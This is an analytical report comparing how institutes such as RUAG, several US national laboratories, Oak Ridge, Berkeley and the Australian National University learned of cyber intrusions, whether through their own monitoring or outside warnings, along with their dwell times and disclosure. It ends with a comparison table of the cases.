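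DNA's *ISRO, Kundakulam power plant alerted of cybersecurity breach* (2019) reported, without attribution, on a few ISRO computers that staff used only for browsing the internet and that had no connection to the internal network. This account resembles NPCIL's explanation and may be true, but no named ISRO official gave it. ISRO reportedly received a warning, but the public does not know whether it found an intruder. Both organisations seem to have received the same alert on the same day, but the sample that circulated in October pointed to Kudankulam, and only NPCIL had to explain itself.

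### What a foreign warning depends on

A warning from abroad depends on someone there seeing the attack. This is more likely when the intruders reuse their tools and servers against many victims, as Turla's operators did across Europe, than when they set up new servers for a single target. Of the twelve control servers in GovCERT's table, only one had a Swiss web address. The Swiss authorities could not simply inspect the others, but investigators in Austria or Germany could search the ones in their own countries for traces of RUAG. How the partner actually found RUAG is not public.

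The partner must then be willing to reveal what it saw. Like a public accusation, a tip can endanger the partner's source, and it may help a commercial or political rival. GovCERT.ch argues that sharing is worthwhile because attackers who risk exposure everywhere must choose fewer targets or build new tools for each one. That argument is strongest between countries that expect tips in return. A security company, by contrast, can gain customers and reputation from a discovery, but it has no obligation to warn a foreign institute that pays it nothing.

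Finally, the partner needs to know whom to call. Domestic police can telephone a victim directly, as they apparently did with JAXA, but a foreign service normally goes through its counterpart. Switzerland had an intelligence service with regular foreign contacts and an emergency team that already worked with RUAG, so the warning reached the company at once. In India, the warning seems to have depended partly on Singh, a former official who knew how to reach the national coordinator. It arrived quickly, within about a day, but an institute cannot count on having someone like Singh available.

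The tip helped RUAG greatly, because it arrived during the intruders' most productive months and the company had not found them in over a year. But a warning from abroad can be hard to use. Intelligence services commonly share information on condition that the recipient asks permission before passing it on, so the victim may get as little detail as some recipients of FBI warnings did, and it cannot question the source. If its logs are poor, the victim may search for weeks, find nothing and not know whether the warning was a false alarm or the intruder is well hidden.

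Such conditions can also delay disclosure, although there is no evidence that they did so in Switzerland, where the officials' wish to keep watching is enough to explain the delay. The conditions matter less once the victim has its own evidence. GovCERT could publish RUAG's traffic figures and the attackers' addresses without revealing who had sent the tip, because both came from RUAG's logs and computers. An institute without such logs would have only the tip, which it might not be allowed to disclose.

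## United States national laboratories, 2020 to 2025

The warnings to RUAG and NPCIL each concerned a single victim, but on 13 December 2020 the American security company FireEye warned thousands of organisations at once that a program they used to manage their networks might contain a back door, a hidden means of remote access. One of them was the US Department of Energy, which oversees the country's national laboratories. These include Los Alamos and Sandia, which work on nuclear weapons, and Idaho, which tests reactors. In 2020, 2023 and 2025 the laboratories or the department learned of intrusions because of events elsewhere, even though the laboratories are well funded and have good reason to expect foreign spies.

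### A second telephone

In late November 2020, FireEye, which investigates computer intrusions for other organisations, received an alert that one of its own employees' accounts had registered a second phone to receive the codes that staff enter with their passwords. FireEye's chief executive told Congress that such registrations are common when a popular new phone comes out (Mandia, 2021, *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc*). FireEye's staff checked anyway and found that the employee had not registered a new phone, which meant that an intruder had.

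FireEye put about 100 people on the investigation. On 8 December it announced that attackers, probably working for a state, had broken in and accessed the tools it uses to test customers' defences. It still did not know how they had entered. The earliest trace of them was on a server running Orion, a network-monitoring program made by the Texas company SolarWinds. Mandia testified in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Open Hearing* (2022) that FireEye's analysts then took apart an Orion update of 18,000 files. They worked through more than a million lines of assembly code, the low-level instructions that a processor runs, and found code that did not belong there.

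FireEye told SolarWinds on 12 December, and on 13 December it published a description of the malware and signatures that any organisation could use to search its own systems. The same day, the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, issued an emergency directive to government bodies, according to *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response (infographic)* (2021) by GAO, Congress's audit office.

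### Why so few customers noticed

Russia's foreign intelligence service had access to SolarWinds's systems from as early as January 2019, according to GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022). That autumn, the intruders put harmless code into the company's Orion software to see whether it would reach customers. From February 2020, they inserted a back door by tampering with the process that turns source code into a finished product, so a programmer who reread the source code would have found nothing wrong. SolarWinds then signed the altered updates as its own, and nearly 18,000 customers received one.

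FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) explains how the malware avoided detection. The malware stayed inactive for up to two weeks after installation so that nobody would connect its first activity with the update. It also looked for security tools, stopped or disabled some of them, and made its traffic look like that of a genuine Orion feature.

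The intruders did nothing further to most customers. They chose roughly 100 organisations to exploit, stole passwords and digital keys there, and then logged in as employees. They usually connected from addresses in the victim's own country, often used separate servers for each victim, and removed the back door once they had working logins. A victim that searched in December might therefore find the altered update but little sign of what the intruders had done with it.

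The government's own detection system, Einstein, missed the SolarWinds campaign. Suderman (2021), in *SolarWinds hackers gained access to high-level Homeland Security emails*, reports that a CISA official told Congress the technology was a decade old and had "grown somewhat stale". American intelligence agencies were also poorly placed to help, because the law restricts their monitoring of domestic infrastructure and the hackers had rented servers inside the United States. Japan's 2025 law leaves a similar gap because it excludes traffic that stays within the country.

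### Two earlier sightings

The US Justice Department saw suspicious traffic in May 2020, before FireEye noticed the hack, according to Techzine's *‘Department of Justice already knew of SolarWinds hack in May 2020’*, which summarises a Wired investigation. The department apparently did not understand what the traffic meant, and it had previously said that it learned of the hack on 24 December.

Palo Alto Networks, another security company, came closer to finding the back door. On 29 September its Orion server looked up an internet address belonging to the attackers. On 5 October the server connected again and downloaded a malicious program, which the company's software blocked. Staff isolated the server, confirmed that they had lost nothing and notified SolarWinds, but they thought it was a one-off attack. FireEye found the back door almost ten weeks later.

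Mandia told the senators that an Orion update was "the last place you'd look for an intrusion". That was true for FireEye, which started from an odd login and had to work backwards, but less true for Palo Alto Networks, whose first alarm came from the Orion server. Both companies had capable staff, but FireEye had a confirmed theft and kept investigating until it had explained it. Palo Alto Networks had stopped the attack, so it had less reason to take a supplier's software apart.

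FireEye also chose to disclose the intrusion. The committee's chairman, Mark Warner, pointed out that the law did not require it to, and wondered whether the country would otherwise still be unaware of the attack. Mandia said companies hesitate because they fear lawsuits, a falling share price and bad publicity. He proposed that a small group of agencies and companies, the ones likely to see attacks first, should exchange warnings in confidence. FireEye would presumably have belonged to this group. The scheme would probably speed up notification, but the public could hear less.

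### The search at the Department of Energy

Customers who read FireEye's warning had to find out whether they ran an affected version of Orion and whether anyone had used the back door. Records of domain name look-ups could help with both. The malware found its control server by looking up a name that included the victim's network name in a reversible code, so anyone with records of those look-ups could decode them into a list of infected organisations. Microsoft could also detect some intrusions, because the intruders often went on to its cloud email service. Its president, Brad Smith, told the Senate hearing that Microsoft could see the attack only at that point. GAO reports that Microsoft told several federal agencies that intruders had breached their unclassified systems, but does not name the agencies.

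It is therefore unclear whether the Department of Energy received a specific warning or found the malware after the general one. Either way, it acted within days. *DOE Update on Cyber Incident Related to Solar Winds Compromise* (2020) reports that the department disconnected all the software it had identified as vulnerable.

Politico broke the news of the breach on Thursday 17 December, four days after FireEye's warning, and the department confirmed it the same day. Vasquez and Sobczak (2020), in *‘This is bad.’ Hacking chaos engulfs FERC, DOE, Microsoft*, relay Politico's claim that the hackers had hit Sandia and Los Alamos. Both laboratories referred questions to the department, whose statement mentioned neither. According to The Hill's *Energy Dept., nuclear agency breached as part of massive cyberattack*, the department did confirm that the malware had affected business networks of the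 National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department that maintains the nuclear stockpile.

Politico's report also covered the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates gas and power transmission. In March 2021, a former official told the Associated Press that the hackers had obtained the private schedules of the energy secretary and others. CRN's *SolarWinds Hackers Got DHS Head Chad Wolf’s Emails* includes the Energy Department's reply.

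| Claim | Where it came from | Official response |
|---|---|---|
| Malware reached business networks, including the NNSA's | The department's spokesperson | Confirmed |
| Hackers got into Sandia and Los Alamos | Politico, relayed by Vasquez and Sobczak | The laboratories deferred to a statement that named neither |
| FERC suffered the most damage | Officials quoted by Politico | A commissioner said there was no conclusive evidence of access or theft |
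| Hackers obtained senior officials' schedules | One former official, quoted by Suderman | The department told CRN it had no evidence of a breach of the network that holds them |

The department said the malware had not affected "mission essential national security functions". This is compatible with Politico's report, because Politico's sources described intruders on networks and the department described which functions still worked properly. DW's *Cyberattack on US Department of Energy* (2020) nevertheless treats the statement as a denial of the report. The operators of Kudankulam had given a similar answer a year earlier when they said the plant's control systems were safe.

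The reports on Sandia and Los Alamos could mean either that the laboratories had installed the update, which put the malware on their networks, or that the intruders had gone on to exploit it there. A laboratory that had only installed the update was still likely to be listed as a victim, although the intruders went on to exploit only about a hundred organisations. CRN describes Politico's finding as "suspicious activity" in the laboratories' networks, which fits either case. The department could have clarified this by disclosing whether anyone had used the back door there.

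### How long the intruders had

There is no public date for when the hackers entered the department's networks, but the malware can be used to estimate it. One altered file carries a signature dated 24 March 2020. A customer that installed it at once would have had working malware on its network from early April, a little over eight months before FireEye's warning. The dwell time was shorter if the department installed the update later. It could also have been longer, since CISA warned that Orion was not the hackers' only way in.

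How long the intruders went undetected is somewhat clearer for the two companies at the centre of the case. They were in SolarWinds' network for up to 23 months. They were in FireEye's for "several months" before it spotted them, according to Urgent Communications' *SolarWinds attackers lurked for ‘several months’ in FireEye’s network*, although Mandia said they were active for only a few hours at a time, sometimes a week apart. Because FireEye's business is finding intruders, its delay makes it hard to blame a laboratory for missing the same people, or to assume that a laboratory would have found them.

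GAO found that federal agencies had preserved their data to varying degrees, which limited the evidence investigators could collect. FireEye had advised customers to consider preserving affected machines before installing SolarWinds' repaired software. An agency ordered to remove the danger quickly has a motive to reinstall its machines without preserving them, as RUAG did. The Department of Energy has not published an account of what the intruders took from it.

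### Knowing which software to check

Customers can use a warning about a supplier's product only if they know where they have installed it. A former official told the Associated Press that the Federal Aviation Administration struggled for weeks to work out how many of its servers ran SolarWinds software. In mid-February 2021 the agency said the hack had not affected it, but a few days later it said it was still investigating.

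The Energy Department would probably still have trouble searching its systems for a compromised product. Its inspector general spent two and a half years, until March 2025, auditing how it manages the risks of buying technology. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Improvements Needed to Address the Department of Energy’s Exposure to Information Technology* (2026) reports that the department had no accurate inventory of its critical software and might therefore be slow to respond when intruders compromise a product. The auditors attribute part of the difficulty to the department's decentralised structure and varied work. Those features are hard to change because laboratories that do very different research will buy very different software.

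In December 2020 the department said it had disconnected everything "identified as being vulnerable". Without a complete inventory, it could not be sure that it had identified every copy of the vulnerable software. An institute's statement that it found no evidence of theft has the same weakness, because it also depends on how thorough the search was.

### Idaho, where the hackers announced themselves

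On 20 November 2023, Idaho National Laboratory learned, without having to search, that outsiders had stolen personnel data. A group calling itself SiegedSec claimed responsibility and published the data online. The group made no ransom demand, according to OODA Loop's *Personal Information of 45,000 Individuals Stolen in Idaho National Laboratory Data Breach*. Its members were hacktivists, who break into computers for political ends or publicity, so their aim was probably to publish the files, not to extort money.

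The laboratory confirmed the breach the same day. SiliconANGLE's *Data stolen in hack of nuclear energy testing facility Idaho National Lab* (2023), published that evening, quotes its spokesperson, Lori McNamara. No other institute discussed so far confirmed a breach so quickly, but Idaho had little choice, because anyone could look at the stolen files. OODA Loop credits the laboratory with detecting the breach, but the laboratory said only that it "became aware" of it. The timing suggests it learned from the hackers' post or from someone who had seen it.

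Idaho National Laboratory's *November 2023 data breach update* (2023) explains that the data came from Oracle HCM, a federally approved personnel system run by an outside supplier, and not from the laboratory's own network. Vumetric's *U.S. nuclear research lab data breach impacts 45,000 people* (2023) quotes a later, narrower statement that the breach affected only a test environment in the cloud. A test environment is a copy of a system in which organisations try out changes without disturbing the real one.

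The test copy evidently contained real people's records. The laboratory reported in filings with state regulators that the breach affected 45,047 people. The Record's *More than 45,000 affected by cyberattack on Idaho nuclear research lab* puts the laboratory's workforce at just over 5,700. The rest of those affected were former employees, spouses and dependents. The files included names, Social Security numbers and salaries. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the breach did not affect staff who started after 1 June 2023. Someone most likely copied the personnel database into the test environment around that date and did not update it afterwards.

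If so, the copy had been there for more than five months. It is unclear whether Oracle or the laboratory was supposed to be monitoring it. SiliconANGLE dates the breach to the night of Sunday 19 November, and The Record to 20 November. If either date is right, the hackers published the stolen data within about a day of entering. But both reports may be giving the date of publication, in which case the hackers could have been inside for longer.

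Idaho National Laboratory could report exactly how many people its breach affected, whereas RUAG and JAXA could describe their losses only in general terms. The laboratory could count everyone in the test copy of its personnel database without proving which entries the hackers had read. American states also require organisations to notify people whose personal data has leaked, so someone has to count them. No similar law would require a laboratory to list stolen reactor designs. The published files show only the minimum that was taken, because the hackers could have withheld others.

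### SharePoint in July 2025

The third case began with a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for storing and sharing documents. Hackers were exploiting the flaw before a complete fix existed, and it came to light in mid-July 2025. Salem (2025), in *Chinese hackers breach NNSA software, Microsoft says*, reports that Microsoft published its findings on 22 July. The company blamed three Chinese groups, dated the first attacks to 7 July or earlier, and was still investigating other attackers. The attacks affected hundreds of organisations, including the NNSA, that ran SharePoint on their own servers.

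As in 2020, the news about the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) came from an unnamed person who spoke to a reporter. beSpacific's *US Nuclear Weapons Agency Breached in Microsoft SharePoint Hack* quotes Bloomberg's article, whose source was not authorised to speak publicly and said that hackers had also reached other parts of the Department of Energy. The NNSA referred questions to the department. By Wednesday 23 July the department had confirmed the breach by email and said that very few systems were affected, according to *Microsoft SharePoint vulnerability impacts U.S. nuclear agency systems* (2025).

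The department said that the attacks "began affecting" it on Friday 18 July. Cyber Daily quotes a version of the statement that includes the NNSA. If hackers first got in that day, disclosure came five days after entry, and the dwell time was shorter still. If 18 July is when the department first noticed a problem, the hackers could have been inside since about 7 July. The department would need to check its server logs for those eleven days to rule this out.

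On either reading, this intrusion was far shorter than SolarWinds. The attackers in this case exploited a flaw at hundreds of organisations within two weeks, and so many break-ins in so short a time are hard to overlook. The SolarWinds hackers infected many more organisations but went further at only about 100 of them, working slowly and using different servers for each.

The department attributed the limited damage to its "very capable cybersecurity systems" and its widespread use of Microsoft's cloud. The second reason is plausible, because an organisation that keeps its documents in the cloud has fewer SharePoint servers of its own to attack. This does not show that the cloud is safer in general. The SolarWinds hackers used stolen keys to read email in Microsoft's cloud service, and JAXA's intruders logged in to the same service with staff accounts. Smith, whose company sells the service,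 had urged organisations in 2021 to move to the cloud so that attacks would be easier to see.

Nobody has reported a loss of classified information. The Bloomberg source knew of no loss of sensitive data either, and CPO Magazine cites similar assurances from anonymous sources in the Washington Post. All of these sources spoke within days of the breach, almost certainly before investigators had finished. JAXA also reported no leak at first, but reversed itself seven months later.

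A SharePoint customer that only installed the update could still have had intruders in its systems. According to GAO, hackers who attacked Exchange, Microsoft's mail server, in early 2021 installed small programs that gave them remote access even after the customer had repaired the flaw.

### When there is only one victim

If each of 100 victims of a campaign has an independent 2 per cent chance of noticing it within a year, the probability that at least one notices is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87 per cent. With one victim, it is 2 per cent. These figures are invented, and real victims' chances are not independent, since many use the same security products and miss the same things. But the calculation shows why a laboratory with mediocre monitoring can still learn of a widespread attack fairly soon, and why this is no evidence that it would notice an attack aimed at it alone.

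The SolarWinds case also shows that one victim noticing an attack may not be enough to alert the others. The Justice Department and Palo Alto Networks each saw part of the attack, but neither sighting led to a public warning. A victim who notices an intrusion has to trace it to something that others share, such as a supplier's update, and then tell them. If a spy got into Sandia with one employee's stolen password, there would be no compromised product for another victim to discover and report to the supplier.

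Spies have reasons to attack many targets at once. Microsoft estimated that at least 1,000 engineers had worked on the SolarWinds operation. The estimate is rough, and a high number suits Microsoft because the hackers had entered its own systems, but an operation of anything like that size is easier to justify if it gives access to a hundred networks. Stealing a password takes much less work, so an intelligence service that wants documents from one laboratory can try that first and save its more elaborate tools for targets where that fails.

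SiegedSec exposed the weakness of Idaho National Laboratory's test environment because it wanted publicity. An intelligence service would have avoided publicity and could have used the same employee records to choose people to approach or blackmail. The published breach does not rule out that an intelligence service had already copied the records.

The alert that started FireEye's inquiry would have worked even if FireEye had been the only victim, because it depended on a single account and on somebody asking an employee about a phone. A laboratory can catch an intruder this way without outside help, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory noticed one itself in 2011. But laboratories that use this method have to follow up alerts even though nearly all of them are caused by employees with new phones.

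## Institutes that found the intruder themselves: Oak Ridge in 2011 and the Australian National University in 2019

Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee and the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra each found a capable intruder on its own network and then publicly described the intrusion. Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California, which like Oak Ridge had Department of Energy funding, had already caught a foreign spy in 1986 after looking into an error in its accounts.

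### Seventy-five cents at Lawrence Berkeley

In August 1986 the accounts for Berkeley's shared computers were off by 75 cents. Clifford Stoll, an astronomer on his second day as a systems manager there, was given the
discrepancy as his first assignment, according to Sifton, in *Hunt the hacker*. Someone had created a user account without a billing address, so the accounting program could not balance its books. *Stalking the Wily Hacker* (Stoll, 1988) adds that the National Computer Security Center, a US government body, soon sent a message that someone at Berkeley had tried to break into one of the center's computers. Berkeley therefore saw the first sign itself, but the center's message would have alerted it anyway.

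Staff attached printers to the incoming lines to record every key the intruder pressed. The printers were separate from the computers, so even with a system manager's powers he could not see them or erase the printouts. He switched off the computers' accounting and audit records whenever he could.

The laboratory let the intruder continue for ten months while it traced him. He tried to enter about 450 computers, most of them at military sites and defence contractors, and got into more than 30. Almost nobody else noticed, although several military bases had detected intruders on their telephone lines and not bothered to trace the calls. One contractor's telephone bills showed that the attacks had begun many months before the discrepancy appeared in Berkeley's accounts. Stoll and colleagues planted invented files about missile defence research, and the intruder spent more than an hour reading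 them, which gave technicians in Germany time to complete the trace. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Astronomer Snared Spy Ring* reports that in 1989 a West German official announced the arrest of three hackers accused of selling military passwords and codes to the Soviet KGB.

### Oak Ridge, 7 to 15 April 2011

Oak Ridge does energy research and houses some of the world's fastest computers. On 7 April 2011 its staff began receiving emails that appeared to come from the benefits department and contained a link for more information. The laboratory's spokeswoman, Barbara Penland, told Route Fifty (2011) that more than 500 arrived, and Threatpost puts the number of recipients at 573. Early reports said nearly 60 people had clicked the link. Jeff Smith, the deputy director for operations, later put the figure at 48, according to *Perfect storm for ORNL cyber attack* (2011). That is 8 to 10 per cent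 of the recipients.

The link exploited a flaw in Internet Explorer that Microsoft had not yet patched. The malware infected only two machines, but the user of one had administrative privileges, which gave the intruders access to other accounts.

According to eWeek, the laboratory's technical staff found malware on one system early in the week of 11 April and kept watching. By the end of the week they saw what seemed to be attempts by the malware to send data out, so they recommended stronger action. In *Oak Ridge hit by cyber attack* (Hale, 2011), the laboratory's director, Thom Mason, says managers decided around midnight on Friday 15 April to disconnect it from the internet. The intruders had therefore been inside for at most a week when staff first noticed them, and for about eight days when the laboratory shut them out. Penland said the laboratory detected the attack "almost immediately",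 which is probably true of the outgoing data but less true of the initial break-in.

Accounts of how much data the intruders took differ. Mason said the laboratory had detected no large-scale copying. In SC Magazine's *Department of Energy-funded lab silenced by APT attack*, Penland said that up to one gigabyte of encrypted data had left. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of Oak Ridge National Laboratory* gives "approximately one gigabyte", which turns the upper limit into an estimate. If the intruders encrypted the files before sending them, as spies commonly do, the laboratory could measure how much data left but could not read it. The Department of Energy later wrote that the attackers had failed to get sensitive and classified documents. It did not explain how it knew, but investigators may have inferred this from which files the infected machines could reach.

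Oak Ridge suspended its staff's email and web access but kept its supercomputing centre and some projects connected, according to *ORNL Minimal Internet Experience* (Hicks, 2012), a set of the laboratory's own slides. Newspapers reported, less precisely, that it had cut itself off. External email returned on the evening of 19 April, but web access was still off ten days after the decision to disconnect. Hicks advises other laboratories to settle in advance who is in charge, who must approve a disconnection and which functions, such as finance and emergency management, need to stay online. Oak Ridge presumably had to work some of this out during the incident.

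Mason and Penland answered reporters' questions within days. They had little choice but to admit that something had happened, since a laboratory with 4,300 employees can't shut off its email unnoticed. But they also volunteered how the intruders got in, how many people had clicked and roughly how much data the intruders took, which outsiders couldn't have worked out from the email shutdown.

An earlier breach helps explain why Oak Ridge acted quickly and spoke openly in 2011. In 2007 hackers sent its staff seven different fraudulent emails, and about 11 employees opened the attachments, according to ABC News' *Hackers Launch Cyberattack on Federal Labs*. The laboratory then had to write to 12,000 former visitors, warning them that thieves might have their Social Security numbers. Mason said he cut internet access in 2011 partly to avoid a repeat.

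Some analysts objected to Mason's description of the attack as an "advanced persistent threat", the industry's term for a skilled and patient intruder. John Pescatore of the research company Gartner told Computerwoche that victims used the phrase as an excuse. He said "advanced" meant only that the attack had got past the defences, and "persistent" that the victim had taken too long to find it. His point about defences is fair to Oak Ridge, where an ordinary fraudulent email reached a computer with far too many privileges. The charge of slow detection is less fair, because a week is short by the standards of almost any espionage case.

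### The Australian National University, 2018 to 2019

ANU is a public research university whose staff often work with the Australian government on defence and security. It announced a breach on 4 June 2019 and published a 20-page account, *Incident report on the breach of the Australian National University's administrative systems*, on 2 October. The dates below come from that report and from articles quoting it at length in Computerworld (2019) and iTnews (*ANU hackers built 'shadow ecosystem' to stay hidden for six weeks*).

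| Date | What the intruders did | What ANU noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 9 November 2018 | Stole a senior staff member's login with an email that worked as soon as someone previewed it | Nothing |
| November 2018 | Turned an old server into a base and copied personal data from administrative databases | Nothing |
| 30 November 2018 | Lost the base while they were erasing their traces from it | Nothing, although its own routine firewall change had shut them out |
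| December 2018 | Set up a second base and emailed 40 staff who had privileged accounts | IT staff found the base and shut it down, but took it for an isolated event |
| February 2019 | Tried to get back in and apparently failed | Nothing |
| April 2019 | | A search for intruders turned up suspicious traffic |
| 17 May 2019 | | Investigators established that someone had stolen data, and told the vice-chancellor that day |

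ANU puts the dwell time at about six weeks because it counts only the period when the intruders were most active. The time from entry to detection was about five months. IT staff had in effect caught the intruders after five or six weeks, when they closed the second base in December, but they did not ask where the base had come from.

The search in April was a "baseline threat hunting exercise". In threat hunting, analysts search records for signs of an intruder without waiting for an alarm. A baseline is a description of normal activity, which they need to recognise anything unusual. ANU was doing this because of an earlier breach, which it had disclosed in May 2018 and which press reports blamed on Chinese hackers. The analysts could tell from the traffic that these were different intruders. ANU's summary does not make clear whether the traffic dated from November or from the intruders'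 later attempts to return.

ANU then brought in the defence contractor Northrop Grumman to lead the investigation. The university's staff had noticed that something was wrong, but they needed several weeks and outside specialists to discover the theft.

### What ANU could not recover

The intruders wiped logs, files and whole disks as they went, but they had only partly cleaned the server they lost access to on 30 November. Most of the technical detail in the report comes from that server. According to the Illawarra Mercury, the intruders extracted the records with their own program, so details of what they took did not appear in ANU's logs. Investigators could not recover copies of the stolen files, though in some cases they could work out the files' size.

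In June ANU did not know how much data the intruders had taken, so it warned staff and students that they might have taken everything in the databases, which went back 19 years and covered some 200,000 people. By October ANU estimated that the intruders had taken about 700 megabytes, based on roughly how long the copying had lasted and incomplete figures for the volume. Millhouse (2019), in *Report Reveals Data Breach was “a Diamond Heist”*, gives this as 0.035 per cent of the databases.

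Although the percentage is small, the intruders could have taken the most valuable details of everyone in the databases. The percentage implies that the databases held about two terabytes, much of which could be scanned forms, old transactions and other bulky material. Divided among 200,000 people, 700 megabytes comes to 3,500 characters each, and a name, address, date of birth, tax number and bank account fit easily into a few hundred. ANU did not say that the intruders had taken everyone's details, and it acknowledged that it could not tell which records they took or how many.

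ANU also reported finding no forensic evidence that the intruders had touched research data, although they had gained access to other parts of the network. The investigators reasoned that a search of the research systems would have left some trace, as it had in the personnel database. This is plausible because all the surviving evidence points towards the administrative systems, but the intruders erased nearly everything else, so it is hard to be confident about what they did.

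Suthagar Seevaratnam, ANU's head of information security, thought the intruders "didn't get what they wanted because they were stopped twice", according to the student newspaper Woroni (2019). He also argued that outsiders would struggle to interpret the internal jargon in the databases. A criminal in a hurry might give up, but an intelligence service would have plenty of time to work it out.

### Why ANU published so much

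ANU had to tell people in June that someone might have their bank details and passport numbers, but it chose to publish a chronology of its own mistakes four months later. The vice-chancellor, Brian Schmidt, said the aim was to encourage other victims to disclose attacks and to give them something to learn from. ANU worked on the text with Australia's security agencies and left out a few technical details that might have helped imitators. It also had institutional reasons to publish. This was its second breach within a year, and ANU said in its *Annual Report 2019* that it was confident its actions had reassured the university's community.

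ANU waited 18 days between confirming the theft and announcing it. Advisers had warned that publicity would attract other attackers, so the university used the time to strengthen its systems. As they had predicted, someone attacked the network within an hour of the announcement, and the following night someone tried to interfere with the email filter. ANU blocked both attempts. The delay had a definite purpose and ended when the work was done, unlike the secrecy over the extent of the loss in Canada.

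Specialists mostly admired the report. Vanessa Teague, a cybersecurity researcher at the University of Melbourne, called it "honest, technical, detailed" and an example to everyone, according to *ANU incident report on massive data breach is a must-read* (2019). AUSCERT (2019), an Australian incident-response group, urged its members to read it. The Strategist's *Lessons from the ANU cyberattack* welcomed it as a change in how Australian public bodies behave and expressed hope that others would follow.

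The critics drew on the same document. Schmidt had compared the theft to a diamond heist by an "A team", but Bushell-Embling (2019), in *ANU outlines "shockingly sophisticated" cyber attack*, saw "pretty fundamental lapses", including old email systems and a server running expired trial software. Both descriptions can be right, since the intruders wrote their own tools when ordinary ones failed but also found a neglected server with connections across most of the network. Campus Morning Mail called the account comprehensive but careful, and noted that it did not explain what the intruders wanted. The account also did not name a culprit. Michael Shoebridge of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute considered China the most likely suspect and argued that naming a state was the government's job.

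ANU's account is more useful to other institutes than a statement that "a sophisticated actor" had broken in, because it includes the failures. After reading about the December incident, for example, another university can require staff who find a hostile machine to investigate how it got there.

### What made self-detection possible

At all three institutes, somebody's job involved checks that could reveal an intruder. Stoll was balancing the accounts, Oak Ridge's specialists were watching the network, and ANU had assigned analysts to search for intruders. At KINAC, by contrast, the firewall recorded an infection for six months and nobody read the log.

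Investigators also need evidence that the intruder has not erased. Berkeley deliberately kept its printers out of the intruder's reach. At Oak Ridge, the tools that tracked the malware were on the network as well as on the infected machines. ANU was less well protected, but the intruders did not wipe the traffic data that its analysts searched, probably because a device they did not control had recorded it.

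A log is of little use to someone who does not know what it should contain. A discrepancy of 75 cents was enough to stand out because the accounts had to balance to the cent. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, another Department of Energy site, had a similarly strict rule for powerful accounts. In the summer of 2011, intruders there took over an account server that the laboratory shared with a business partner. According to Dark Reading, an alarm went off when they tried to recreate an account and raise its privileges. Few people have a good reason to do this, so the alarm would seldom have gone off by mistake. Traffic from scientists' computers varies much more, so its baseline is looser.

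The authority to disconnect systems determines what staff can do once they find an intruder, though it doesn't help them find one. Oak Ridge's managers used it in the middle of the night, and Pacific Northwest's used it within hours of the alarm. Berkeley had the same authority but left the intruder connected, with an operator ready to cut him off if he began deleting files. ANU's experience in December shows a drawback, because IT staff could shut down a hostile machine immediately, and once they had, the problem seemed to be over.

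### Preparation, luck and noise

Schmidt said ANU would have missed the intrusion without the upgrades it made after the 2018 breach, according to Times Higher Education's *Personal data seized in Australian National University hack*. He had an interest in saying so, but The Strategist reached the same conclusion, and nothing else explains why anyone was searching in April. The upgrades were also unfinished. In its report, which SecAlerts quotes, ANU attributed the slow progress to the age and complexity of its network.

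ANU was lucky that a routine firewall change cut the intruders off before they had finished cleaning their first base. Otherwise, the university could have said very little about what they had done. The change may also have helped with detection, because it forced them to send more fraudulent emails and keep trying to return. If they had copied the records, erased their traces and left for good in November, the search in April might well have found nothing.

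Oak Ridge benefited more from a noisy attacker. The intruders sent more than 500 emails to one laboratory, and their malware tried to send data out within about a week. They were attacking other laboratories at the same time, and the government's computer emergency team had issued a general warning about such emails the day before. The laboratory's monitoring was good enough to catch the intrusion, but the Department of Energy's security was not unusually strong in general. According to Nextgov's *$2 Million Tab for DoE Computer Break-Ins* (2011), the department's auditors found 60 per cent more network weaknesses in 2011 than the year before and put the cost of recovering from that year's attacks at over two million dollars.

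Quieter intruders spent 37 days in the systems of the Jefferson Lab, a physics laboratory in Virginia under the same department, before they were detected. Morris and Kowalski (2012), in *Jefferson Lab Cyber Security Event*, date the start of the attack to mid-April 2011, when it seems to have hit several of the department's sites. The intruders took over two of the laboratory's web servers on 24 May and explored for five weeks. They gained control of its Windows systems on 28 June and copied data out in the early hours of 29 or 30 June. The laboratory detected them on the morning of 30 June, after the data had been taken, and blocked access to all its sensitive areas within hours.

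Pacific Northwest's staff had also missed intruders who spent weeks quietly exploring the network. Each of these laboratories detected the intruders only when they raised their privileges or moved data. Detection at that point can limit a theft that takes weeks, but it comes too late if the intruder needs only one night.

The intruder at Berkeley was more conspicuous than any of the others. He tried to break into about 450 computers, and hardly any of their owners reacted. A conspicuous attack is easier to detect only if someone is prepared to follow up a small oddity. Berkeley was lucky that the intruder had set up the account incorrectly, but it was more unusual that the lab assigned someone to explain a discrepancy that most organisations would have written off.

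Laboratories that had caught intruders themselves still wanted outside help. In 2012 Morris and Kowalski asked whether ESnet, which links the Department of Energy's laboratories, should monitor their traffic, and whether someone else could watch their systems outside working hours. Jefferson Lab's intruders had copied its data early in the morning, and Pacific Northwest's staff had spent the Fourth of July weekend rebuilding their network.

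## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Oak Ridge and ANU found their own intruders, but most of the other victims did not. The table below answers the five questions for seventeen intrusions. It splits the question of how long each stage took into two columns, one for dwell time and one for disclosure delay. It also lists who noticed the intruder separately from who told the public, because these were often different. At JAXA, for example, the police apparently noticed the intrusion and a newspaper revealed it.

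| Victim | Who noticed first | How the victim learned | Dwell time | Disclosure delay | Who made it public | Known loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, 2011 | Own staff | Monitored its network | About a week | About a week | The laboratory, after shutting off its email | Up to 1 GB, encrypted |
| ANU, 2018–19 | Own staff | Searched for intruders | About 5 months | 5–9 weeks | The university | About 700 MB (estimate), records unknown |
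| Japan's nuclear regulator, 2019–20 | Own staff, apparently | Noticed odd traffic | 13–15 months | Unclear, final report in 2021 | The regulator | Unknown |
| NRC, Canada, 2014 | Signals agency (CSE) | Unknown | Secret | 41 days | The government | Over 40,000 files |
| RUAG, 2014–16 | Probably a foreign intelligence service | Swiss intelligence service called | 15 months or more | 5 months | Newspapers | About 23 GB of traffic, contents unknown |
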